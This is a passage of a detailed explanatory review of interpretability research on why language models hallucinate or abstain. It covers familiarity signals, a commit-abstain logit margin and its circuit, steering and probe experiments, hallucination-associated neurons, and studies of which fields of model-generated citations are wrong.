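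To find where the judgement arises, Fu and colleagues corrupted the model's representation of the question's subject, then restored the original activity one layer at a time and checked when the yes/no judgement recovered. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, restoration had the largest effect about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier work by other researchers had located factual recall about one-third of the way through. Training showed a similar pattern. Teaching Qwen2.5-7B new facts mostly changed its early and middle layers, while training its judgement mostly changed late ones.

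This suggests that the judgement is a separate step after recall, but the figure for recall comes from a different study of different models, and a model might form any yes/no reply in its later layers. The late signal also appeared whether the judgement was right or wrong, so its position is little evidence of whether the model had used the recalled fact.

Teaching models new facts raised accuracy but made their judgement of whether they could answer less reliable in six of seven models. This is better evidence that a model's knowledge can improve without its judgement improving too. Apart from the collapse in Qwen2.5-3B, the drops in AUROC were small, at 0.016 to 0.042. Qwen2.5-7B became less likely to judge wrongly that it could answer and more likely to judge wrongly that it couldn't, whereas false confidence in the 32B model increased by 11 percentage points. Training the judgement after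 the facts raised the AUROC above its original level in all seven models and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

Fu and colleagues also tested directly whether related material raises the judgement. They placed short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, leaving out any text that contained the right answer:

| Text before the question | Average judgement, $J$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
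| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

Incorrect sentences on the topic made the model most confident and slightly less accurate. Unrelated words cut its confidence by more than two-thirds without hurting its accuracy. Another test used 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. $J$ was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when they were nearly all the same.

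These figures come from a Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had already trained to judge its own answers. They did not run the same tests on a version without that training, so it is unclear whether the training created this sensitivity. If ordinary models share it, that would strengthen the suspicion that Karpathy's field, as well as his familiar name, led Haiku to treat the question as answerable.

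### Claiming to recognise invented people

All of this assumes that a model can detect when a name is unfamiliar. Yet two current commercial models often claim to recognise people whom researchers made up. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three models whether they knew of a specific real person with a given name, and told them not to guess. The names were those of 995 public figures, along with control names that shared a figure's first name, surname or neither.

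| Share of names the model claimed to recognise | Public figures | Same first name | Same surname | Unrelated invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

All three models falsely recognised unrelated names more often than names that half-matched a celebrity's, which suggests that the models weren't simply confusing the names with those of public figures.

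Some of these claims may be true, because an invented name could also belong to a minor politician or scientist whom the model does know. Wang and Song excluded a name only if it matched someone whose Wikidata entry linked to at least ten Wikipedia-type pages. So the 14% to 20% is best read as an upper estimate of false recognition in the two less cautious models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's lower rate may reflect a stricter threshold for claiming recognition, which would also explain why it claimed to recognise fewer of the real public figures.

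It is also unclear how much these claims affect other answers. In a second task, the models had to label a person's occupation using only a short text that didn't mention it, such as a note about someone joining a choir. GPT-5.6 Luna gave a public figure's remembered occupation 17% of the time but never gave that occupation to the unrelated invented name in the same text, so its knowledge of real people affected the labels. The test was less suited to detecting invented knowledge, since it counted only labels that matched the public figure's occupation and the models were told to rely on the text.

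*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses a stricter measure. It asks 36 frontier models to describe a person and counts the person as recognised only if the answer contains a specific, correct fact that the model could not have guessed or copied from the prompt. This is a better test of whether a model has information about someone, but an invented biography and a reply of "unknown" both score zero, so the score can't show how often models wrongly treat a person as known.

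### How far a familiarity misfire can explain these answers

In the misfire account, a model hallucinates because recognising a name suppresses an abstention that would otherwise have happened. The model recognised Lewandowski but invented a title for him. This supports the claim that a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer, but it doesn't show that recognition suppressed an abstention. The Bielik models also answered nearly every question about fabricated athletes, even though their internal activity marked those names as unfamiliar. Since they almost never abstained on unfamiliar names, recognition can't be what allowed them to answer about Lewandowski.

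Gemma-4-12B is a fairer test because it does abstain, and steering its familiarity direction changes how often it does so. Among the 42 well-known athletes, the unsteered model abstained mainly on those with the lowest familiarity (AUROC 0.955), as the account predicts. If familiarity misfires also explained its answers about obscure and fabricated athletes, the athletes it answered about should have had higher familiarity than those it declined to answer about. But the AUROC for this group was only about 0.6, which is compatible with chance.

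The names in these groups all have low familiarity, so the signal varies little, which partly explains that result. But activity in Gemma's late layers separated the same abstentions from answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Something other than the measured familiarity therefore seems to determine whether the model answers in many of these cases. One possibility is that the model overrides its own signal of not knowing.

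The false claims by Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna could still come from a misfiring familiarity signal. A common surname with a plausible first name might trigger a weak signal, and that might be enough to produce a "yes". It is equally possible that the names registered as unfamiliar and the models answered "yes" anyway. Outside researchers can't tell which happened because they can't measure the models' internal activity.

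A useful comparison would be to ask Haiku to name one paper by each of a set of invented researchers. If it named papers for some of them while its known-answer features stayed as inactive as they were for Batson, those hallucinations would need a different explanation from its hallucination about Karpathy.

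## Answering despite an internal signal of not knowing

Mistaken recognition can't easily explain Gemma-4-12B's answers about athletes with unfamiliar names. Perhaps the model encoded that it lacked the answer, but the signal was too weak to stop it from answering.

Models that reason in writing sometimes state that information is missing and then answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems with a necessary premise missing. A second model, checked against human annotators, judged whether the written reasoning identified the gap. After reinforcement learning on such problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking identified the gap in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%. At least 39% of its unsupported answers therefore followed reasoning that had identified the missing information.

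Many hallucinations come without any written reasoning, so researchers have to look for a signal of not knowing in the model's internal activity. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports one in models that answer questions about images. Their deep layers clearly separated answerable from unanswerable questions, but the models' answers did not reflect that distinction.

### The commit-abstain margin

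The most detailed version of this account comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They examine the moment just before a model writes its first token and divide its vocabulary into two sets. The abstaining set $\mathcal{A}$ has 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unclear". The answering set $\mathcal{C}$ has all the others. If $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ on prompt $x$ (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities), the commit-abstain margin is

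$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

The model leans towards answering when the margin $\Delta$ is positive and towards abstaining when it is negative. The top answering token is $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely as the top abstaining token.

In one published example, Llama 3.2 3B began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. The benchmark labels this open research question unanswerable. The top answering token was about 2,800 times as likely as the top abstaining token (a margin of +7.94).

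Because components add their results to the residual stream, the margin splits into contributions:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

Here $v_k$ is the direct contribution of component $k$, which is either an attention head or a whole MLP layer, and $\kappa$ collects the fixed terms. The components that Nguyen and colleagues call the commit-abstain circuit account for the first three rows below:

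| Part of the model | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| MLP in layer 19 | +8.27 |
| Other circuit components that favoured answering | +4.35 |
| Circuit components that favoured abstaining | −8.09 |
| Everything else, including fixed terms | +3.41 |
| Total | +7.94 |

Subtracting the layer-19 MLP's contribution would leave −0.33, a slight lean towards abstaining. This is only arithmetic, since removing the MLP would also change the input to every later layer.

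When a model always picks its most likely token, the sign of the margin only shows which set the first token comes from. More usefully, this token matched the model's eventual behaviour in 97.6% of cases. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then declined.

### Ten models and three benchmarks

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks:

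- KUQ includes questions to which nobody knows the answer, such as unsolved problems and future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 asks about a passage that may not contain the answer.
- MuSiQue asks questions that require several documents, and the unanswerable versions lack one of them.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across the 30 model-benchmark combinations. Yet it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call this "unsupported commitment", meaning that the model carries information about unanswerability but answers anyway.

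The opposite error was about as common, with a negative margin on about 29% of the answerable questions, averaged over the ten models. Qwen 3.5 9B rarely answered when it shouldn't, but it leaned towards abstaining on 45% of the answerable questions. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards abstaining on 74% of the answerable questions and towards answering fewer than 2% of the unanswerable ones, which makes it hard to call its abstention signal too weak. The models separate answerable from unanswerable questions imperfectly, and the point at which they switch from abstaining to answering varies with the model and the benchmark. With an AUROC near 0.8, they would answer some unanswerable questions wherever that point was.

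Not every failure to abstain is a hallucination, either. "Yes" is a vague but reasonable reply to the question about multiple sclerosis. In the other published example, a passage about a Scottish election says that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and the question is whose key figures returned. Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." This counts as an error because it isn't an abstention, but it corrects the question's false premise. The 27% is therefore the rate of failing to abstain, and the rate of false statements is probably lower.

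The study also excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, as stated in its limitations section. Haiku's answer about Karpathy is in this category, because he has written papers and the question was therefore answerable.

### Finding the circuit

To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each of 72 to 87 candidate heads and MLP layers per model. Each gate multiplies its component's output by a number between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They trained all the gates together because some components may matter only in combination.

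They then continued the training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close them. They labeled a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under the pressure to open. Components whose gates followed the pressure both times were not part of the circuit.

Every model had such a circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of the model's components, with a median of 5.2%. About a quarter of the circuit's components were MLP layers. The sum of the circuit's contributions had the same sign as the full margin on 88% of test questions. In the Scottish example, one of the exceptions, the circuit's contributions came to −5.22 but the full margin was +1.37, so the push to answer came mostly from outside the circuit.

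Nguyen and colleagues describe a pattern in which early components build up a tendency to answer and later ones don't correct it enough. The best evidence is the running total of contributions through the layers, which rises for the first 80% of the model's depth both when the model correctly abstains and when it wrongly answers. The total then drops sharply when the model abstains, but when the model wrongly answers, it keeps rising until about 90% of the depth before it drops. A late correction seems to occur in both cases, but it starts later and is too small when the model wrongly answers.

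The counts of labelled components are weaker evidence for this pattern. Commitment-promoting components do outnumber abstention-promoting ones in the earlier layers of all ten models. However, the label depends on whether a component raises the margin more on answerable or on unanswerable questions, and not on whether it favours answering. The first row below is an example from the paper, and the second applies the same rule to an invented component:

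| Component | Effect on answerable questions | Effect on unanswerable questions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example from the paper | +0.3 | +1.5 | Abstention-promoting |
| Invented selective brake | −0.1 | −3.0 | Commitment-promoting |

The component in the first row always favours answering, although it is labelled as doing the opposite. The component in the second row pushes strongly towards abstention only when the question has no answer, as a component that restrains answering should. Training would keep its gate open because it helps to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so it would be labelled commitment-promoting. The labels therefore don't reliably identify which components restrain answering.

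### Removing and amplifying its parts

This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more often, when it should have made them abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31.7% of test questions flipped from abstaining to answering after this removal, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. The AUROC of the margin also fell by 0.17, compared with about 0.07 after removing the same number of random components. Removing the abstention-promoting components also made the models answer more often, as their label would suggest, with 17.1% of questions flipping to answering and 7.8% to abstaining.

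Nguyen and colleagues call the direction of these flips counterintuitive and conclude that the commitment-promoting components keep answerable and unanswerable questions separate. If some of these components selectively suppress answering, removing them would have both effects.

The results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the abstention-promoting components flipped 52.9% of responses to answering. In four of the ten models, though, it caused more flips to abstaining than to answering. In Ministral 3 14B, for example, 17.5% of responses flipped to abstaining and 2.9% to answering.

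Amplification gives the labels more support, because at moderate strength each group of components pushes the model in the direction its name suggests. Tripling the output of the commitment-promoting components cut wrong abstentions from 32% to 21% and raised the share of unanswerable questions answered from 30% to 42%. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components raised wrong abstentions to about 42% and cut the share of unanswerable questions answered to 20%.

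Amplifying the commitment-promoting components to ten or more times their normal strength almost eliminated wrong abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones to the same degree left most models answering about as many unanswerable questions as before. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the abstention signals cannot guarantee abstention even when nothing competes with them.

Damage to the model could produce the same asymmetry. The paper's own analysis shows that an extreme push drowns out the rest of the residual stream. A model in that state might output almost anything, and any token outside the set of 17 counts as answering. Pushing equally hard along random directions would show how much of the effect comes from damage.

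The best evidence that models fail to use information they have comes from a small classifier trained on the circuit's contributions. Its decision about whether to answer was correct for 81.4% of questions, 12.2 percentage points better than the sign of the margin. A classifier trained on the same number of components outside the circuit did no better than the margin. Summing the contributions into one number evidently loses information that the separate components contain. Part of the gain could come from the wording of the questions, but the classifier still beat the margin by 6.9 points on two benchmarks it was not trained on.

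### An abstaining opening is not yet an abstention

If a model answers because its margin is slightly too high, lowering the margin should make it abstain. Kazei (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. He posed 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and abstained on 147.

A probe on Qwen's activity just before the first token distinguished upcoming abstentions from upcoming wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy. That accuracy might have come from the question's wording rather than the model's own state, so Kazei also trained classifiers on features of the question alone. The best of them reached 82.0%. The probe's advantage was 7.4 percentage points in Qwen, 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, where it was within the noise.

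He then added a vector along the probe's direction to the last layer's output, once, at the end of the prompt. The table gives the results for 30 questions of each type, with the size of the push relative to the typical length of the activity vector:

| Original response | Pushed away from abstaining (1.2×) | Pushed towards abstaining (0.9×) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 10% abstained | 30% abstained |
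| Abstention | 17% abstained, 77% answered wrongly | 100% abstained |
| Correct answer | 93% still correct | 57% still correct |

The push towards abstaining changed the first token. On questions the model had answered wrongly, 97% of the new responses began like an abstention, usually with "As", but only 30% went on to abstain. Asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the unaltered model named Luis Llosa. After the push, its reply began "As of 2024" and then credited Miguel Ángel Martínez instead of the actual director, Jacques Audiard.

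Kazei also forced the first word of the reply without changing the model's internal activity. Starting the reply with "As" produced abstentions in 37% of cases, and starting it with "No" did so in 27%. With only 30 questions, neither figure is clearly different from the 30% from the push. Pushing along two other directions, found by different methods, gave similar rates. The push apparently worked by selecting an opening word.

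This complicates the idea that the margin determines whether the model answers. In the ten-model study, the first token almost always agreed with the rest of the response, but the models had generated those openings themselves. A natural opening presumably comes with other activity that favours abstaining and keeps shaping the response, activity that an artificial opening lacks. The margin can therefore predict the model's behaviour well without causing it.

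The same caution applies to the Haiku experiments that measured only the start of an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues amplified the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt, "I" became the most likely first token, but this does not show how the full response would have ended.

The result was somewhat different in Gemma 2 2B, where a push about six times as long as the model's activity vector turned 87% of wrong answers into abstentions. A push slightly shorter than the vector turned 40% into abstentions, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions at similar strengths. Llama gave too few wrong answers for a proper test.

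### What Qwen was responding to

Kazei used a sparse autoencoder to look for features behind these responses and found one that promotes the word "As". It was active on every abstention and on 49% of the wrong answers, but its average strength was 268 on the abstentions and 93 on the wrong answers. That looks like an abstention signal that was present but too weak to make the model abstain.

However, the signal may have had little to do with missing knowledge. All 147 abstentions were on questions about events after the model's training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year. Qwen got 102 obscure questions about earlier events wrong and abstained on none of them. For instance, it confidently named the wrong Best Actor winner at the 1968 Academy Awards. It seems to have learned to abstain when a question looks recent, so on older questions there may have been no internal signal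 against answering.

The search found nothing comparable for wrong answers. Among 32,768 features, those that best distinguished wrong answers from abstentions represented topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, so a wrong answer is an ordinary attempt in which the fact is missing. The default proposed for Haiku is the reverse. He suggests that post-training determines which default a model has, noting that Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly.

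### Do hallucination neurons contradict this?

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report what seems to be the opposite result: a tiny set of neurons associated with hallucination. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, leaving out abstentions. They then measured how much each MLP neuron contributed while the model was writing the words that contained the answer:

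$$\text{contribution}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

Here $h_t$ is the output of the MLP layer at token $t$, and $h_t^{(j)}$ is neuron $j$'s contribution to it. A classifier was trained on these contributions with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights, fewer than one in a thousand in each model, are the "H-Neurons".

Across six models, classifiers based on these neurons identified wrong answers to new trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers based on the same number of random neurons. They often worked on questions about invented things too, with 95.9% accuracy in Gemma 3 27B. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, accuracy on those questions was only 43.1%, lower than with random neurons.

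Kazei's search and this one asked different questions:

| | Kazei | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses compared | Wrong answers and abstentions | Wrong answers and right answers |
| Moment measured | Before the first token | While writing the answer |
| Units searched | Autoencoder features in one layer | Neurons in all MLP layers |
| Models | Qwen3-1.7B | Six models, 4 to 70 billion parameters |

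Both results can be true, because wrong answers may look different from right ones once the model is writing a name or date, even if no earlier marker distinguishes them from abstentions. Kazei's negative result is also fairly weak, because his autoencoder came from the base version of the model and captured only about half of the variance in the chat version's activity.

There would be a real conflict if the neurons formed a compact mechanism that causes hallucination. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., 2026) tested that idea on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The neurons could still be used to detect hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on a set of web questions.

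The selected neurons were much less distinctive. Of the 22 that the method selected in Gemma, 19 correlated strongly with neurons it left out. Refitting the classifier on resampled data changed the selection considerably, and a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons produced a ranking with at most 25% overlap. The method forces the set to be small, so when many neurons carry nearly the same information, it picks some of them almost arbitrarily.

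Switching the selected neurons off also had little effect. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and switching off random neurons from the same layers as a control gave an accuracy roughly halfway between the two. If the selected neurons make the model hallucinate, accuracy should have risen, though the fall may reflect extra abstentions, which the grading counted as errors.

Gao and colleagues scaled the neurons' activity between zero and three times its normal level. They found that higher activity generally made models more willing to accept false premises, trust misleading text, abandon right answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. They interpret this as "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user even when that means being untruthful. If that is right, the neurons would strengthen the tendency to answer. This would fit the weak-brake account quite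 well, because a stronger tendency to answer requires stronger inhibition to stop it.

### A gate that opens wrongly or a brake that is too weak

In the Haiku account, recognising a name suppresses the features behind abstention, like a gate that opens when it shouldn't. In the weak-brake account, those features stay active, but the push to answer is stronger. The margin can't distinguish them. Suppose that it equals the push to answer, $p$, minus the abstention signal, $s$:

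| Invented numbers | Push to answer, $p$ | Abstention signal, $s$ | Margin, $p - s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on which the model abstains | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Gate opens wrongly | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Brake is too weak | 9 | 6 | +3 |

Both errors have a margin of +3, but different swaps would correct them. Copying the abstention signal from the first prompt ($s = 6$) would restore abstention in the gate case and change nothing in the brake case. Copying the push to answer ($p = 4$) would do the reverse. Both swaps use values that occur naturally.

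The accounts also predict different errors. A familiarity gate should fail mostly on names that the model recognises, while a weak brake can also fail on an invented name if the wording of the question favours an answer strongly enough.

An experiment could pair similar questions, one that a model answers wrongly and one on which it abstains, and record the familiarity of the name, the abstention signal and the push to answer for each. It would then swap these one at a time between the two questions, across all the layers and tokens that carry them, and read the full responses instead of only the first token. Gemma-4-12B would be a sensible choice because its weights are public and it sometimes abstains.

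Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide a useful model for the analysis. They first measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that offered no option to abstain. Then they added that option and estimated the threshold below which each model used it. Leaving out a correction for the difficulty of the question, their rule is

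$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{confidence}), \qquad \text{threshold} = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_C}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gate error would show up as unduly high confidence with a normal threshold, and a brake error as low confidence with a threshold that is lower still.

When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, abstention changed mainly because confidence shifted between answering and abstaining, and less because the decision rule changed. This does not yet favour the gate, because their steering direction probably mixes the signal of not knowing with the decision itself. They built it from the difference between confidence in the best answer and confidence in abstaining, which is nearly the same as the commit-abstain margin.

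The evidence so far suggests different mechanisms in different cases. On the Karpathy prompt, the known-answer features inhibited the "can't answer" features. Gemma-4-12B's answers about unfamiliar athletes fit better with an abstention signal that was too weak to stop them, and Qwen's answers to obscure older questions may have involved no abstention signal. One model could also make several of these errors, even in a single answer.

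### What each method can see

None of these studies used attribution graphs. Nguyen and colleagues' gates act on the original model, so they need no replacement model and leave no error nodes. The gates also cover attention heads, whose attention patterns the original graphs hold fixed. The results come from thousands of questions, so they describe how a model usually behaves, not just how it responds to one prompt.

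This analysis treats a whole MLP layer as a single part, so it cannot show why the layer-19 MLP contributed +8.27 in the multiple sclerosis example. The layer may have responded to the medical topic, or just to a question that invites "Yes" or "No". An attribution graph could split the contribution into features and trace them back to words in the prompt. Probes and steering directions have a similar limitation, because they can separate two groups of responses without showing what the model computed to produce the difference.

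A graph might also help show whether the "can't answer" features were too weak to stop a wrong answer or were switched off by recognition. If they were active but too weak, they can appear in an ordinary graph of the answer, provided that the transcoder captures them and pruning doesn't remove them. If they were switched off, an ordinary graph will omit them.

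## How the parts of a citation go wrong

One attribution graph can cover the question of which sport Michael Jordan plays, because the answer is one word. A reference to a paper takes dozens of tokens and contains several separate facts: the authors, the title, the journal or conference, the year and often a DOI, a registered identifier that links to the publication. A model that has begun to answer can still get any of these wrong.

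### One choice after another

Each field depends on the text that the model has already written. For a prompt $x$ and a reference that starts with its title,

$$P(\text{reference} \mid x) = P(\text{title} \mid x)\; P(\text{authors} \mid x, \text{title})\; P(\text{venue} \mid x, \text{title}, \text{authors}) \cdots$$

and each factor is in turn a product over tokens. The "can't answer" features and the commit-abstain margin bear on the first token of the reply, and so on whether there is a reference at all. They can't by themselves explain why a model adds the wrong authors to a real title.

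An early error also changes what can correctly follow it. If the title doesn't exist, no author list is correct, and the model can only produce a plausible one. Once it has written "Yann", "LeCun" is very likely to follow, whether or not Yann LeCun has written about the topic. The model can therefore look confident in the later tokens of a name even when the attribution is invented.

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) tested how well next-token entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread, detects hallucinations in older Llama 2 and Mistral models. It used answers in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. Entropy separated the first token of such a passage from ordinary text with an AUROC close to 0.8, but did little better than chance on later tokens. These answers drew on supplied documents rather than memory,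 but the same problem probably applies to tracing a citation. A graph for the last token of an invented surname would mostly show the model completing a name, because it had already chosen the person at an earlier token. A reference contains one such choice for each field and each author.

### Which fields fail

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of these errors, *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked nine open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters for references on 50 computer science topics, in batches of 5, 10 and 15 and in eight citation styles. This produced about 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in all. The models had no search tool, and every reply had to fill a template with a title, authors, venue, year and DOI, which left little room to abstain.

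The researchers looked up each reference in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works, by its DOI if it had one and otherwise by its title. They then used GPT-5.4-mini with web search to recheck every reference that didn't fully match, since a database can lack a paper or list only its preprint. Two human experts checked a sample of 200 labels and agreed with 93% of them.

| Field correct, batches of 15 | Qwen2.5-32B | Range over the nine models |
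|---|---|---|
| Authors | 13.1% | 3.4–13.3% |
| Title | 40.2% | 10.9–40.2% |
| Year | 40.6% | 21.5–40.6% |
| Venue | 38.6% | 12.5–38.6% |
| DOI | 53.5% | 6.4–53.5% |
| Whole reference | 8.0% | 0.4–8.0% |

Authors were the weakest field for every model at every batch size. Part of the gap may exist because a list of five names has more chances for error than a single year.

The DOI figure for Qwen2.5-32B is odd. A DOI belongs to one publication, but if both rates cover the same references, at least 13% of them had a correct DOI and a wrong title. The lookup may explain this. When a DOI leads to a record, the software compares the reference with that record, so the DOI matches automatically. A real DOI attached to an unrelated title could then count as correct, unless the second check caught it. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compared a model's DOIs with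 known ones. The model supplied a DOI for 12 of 50 publications, and none was correct, although four led to other records.

The fields also tend to be right together. If they failed independently, multiplying Qwen's five accuracy rates shows that only 0.4% of its references would be entirely correct, but 8.0% were. This is probably because a model knows some famous papers well enough to get every field right. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy rises with a paper's citation count. Models learn the title and first author earliest, and begin to reproduce co-authors and journal names accurately only beyond about 1,000 citations. That would make the author list unreliable even for fairly well-known papers.

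Chen and colleagues found that citation style had no measurable effect, but they used the same template for every style, so the study can't show whether models do better when the authors come first. They also found little difference between the base version of Qwen3-30B, which got 2.3% of its references entirely right in batches of 15, and the instruction-tuned version, which got 3.1%. Naboulsi found a much larger gap between base and tuned models, partly because his base models rarely cited anything. When Chen and colleagues' template forces both versions to cite, the gap mostly disappears. For this pair at least, tuning seems to have affected how accurately the model recalls references much less than how often it cites.

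The weakest field depends on what the user supplies. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash web search and the title and first author of 931 papers, and asked for a full bibliography entry for each. The first author's surname, which was in the prompt, was correct in 91% of entries, and all the surnames were correct in 80%. The worst fields were the DOI, at 75.5%, and the issue number, at 72.0%.

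Many of those errors were omissions. The models left out the DOI in 16% of the entries that should have had one, and the issue number in 25%. The cause is unclear, but a model can evidently give a reference and leave out one part of it, which a single decision at the first token can't explain.

Rao and Callison-Burch also examined which errors occur together. The title was also wrong in 71% of entries with a wrong author, but the author was wrong in only 33% of entries with a wrong title. Of the 1,372 entries with any error, 65% had errors in only one or two fields. Only 1% had at least three fields taken from a different paper.

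Fabricated references that people have caught in submitted or published papers usually have more than one kind of error. In *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), they had an average of 2.24 distinct kinds. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes one with invented authors, an invented title and a valid preprint number that belonged to someone else's paper. These samples probably overstate how often several fields are wrong at once, because a reference with many errors is easier to catch. Some of the caught references have a single glaring error. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found one that gave a real paper's title, venue and DOI correctly but credited it to prominent scholars in the field who had not written it.

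### A separate signal for each field?

If the fields fail separately, a model's internal activity might contain a separate sign of each failure. To test this, Chen and colleagues fed Qwen2.5-32B its own finished references, with markers around each field. For each field, they trained linear probes on the activity at that field's tokens to tell correct entries from wrong ones. The probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own fields, but only 0.46 to 0.59, close to chance, on the others. The researchers conclude that the model encodes each field's errors in a different subspace, with no general signal for a false reference.

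The separation may be less complete than it appears. Titles consist of words and years consist of digits, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other even if the fields share a weaker signal. Training a probe on four fields together and testing it on the fifth would be more likely to detect such a signal. Transfer between fields was also noticeably higher when the researchers repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B.

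The probes also read each field after the model had written it, so they can't show whether the error was determined beforehand. They may partly detect which names and years tend to be wrong. The year probe's AUROC peaked at 0.83 in layer 2 of 64 and then declined. At such an early layer, the probe was probably responding to the digits themselves. The author probe's AUROC was at least 0.89 at every layer and peaked at 0.935 in layer 46, so the middle layers added only a little.

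Older behavioural evidence suggests that one field of a reference, such as the author list, can help to show whether the whole reference is real. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked models, including GPT-4, follow-up questions about references they had produced. The models often gave inconsistent author lists for invented works but recalled the author lists of real works accurately.

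### Scaling the neurons behind each field

Chen and colleagues then looked for individual neurons. They used the same kind of measure as Gao and colleagues had for general hallucination neurons, namely each neuron's share of its MLP layer's output. Averaged over a field's tokens, this gave 1.77 million values per reference. They trained a classifier for each field to predict errors from these values, with two penalties on its weights $w$:

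$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction loss} + \alpha r \lVert w \rVert_1 + \frac{\alpha (1-r)}{2} \lVert w \rVert_2^2, \qquad r = 0.8$$

The first penalty sets most weights to zero, as in the study by Gao and colleagues, and the second makes similar neurons more likely to be selected together. The researchers repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met this threshold. From the neurons selected with the real labels, they kept only those whose higher activity predicted an error, which left 224 for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

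To test whether these neurons cause errors, the researchers multiplied their activity by a factor $\beta$ while Qwen wrote new references. Each row below gives the accuracy of one field when they scaled that field's own neurons:

| Field | Unaltered | Removed ($\beta = 0$) | Quadrupled ($\beta = 4$) | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
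| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Removing the neurons improved titles and authors by about six percentage points, left DOIs almost unchanged and made years and venues somewhat worse. Each condition covered only about 100 references (two styles, ten topics and five references per prompt), so six points is about six references. For two independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is also about six points.

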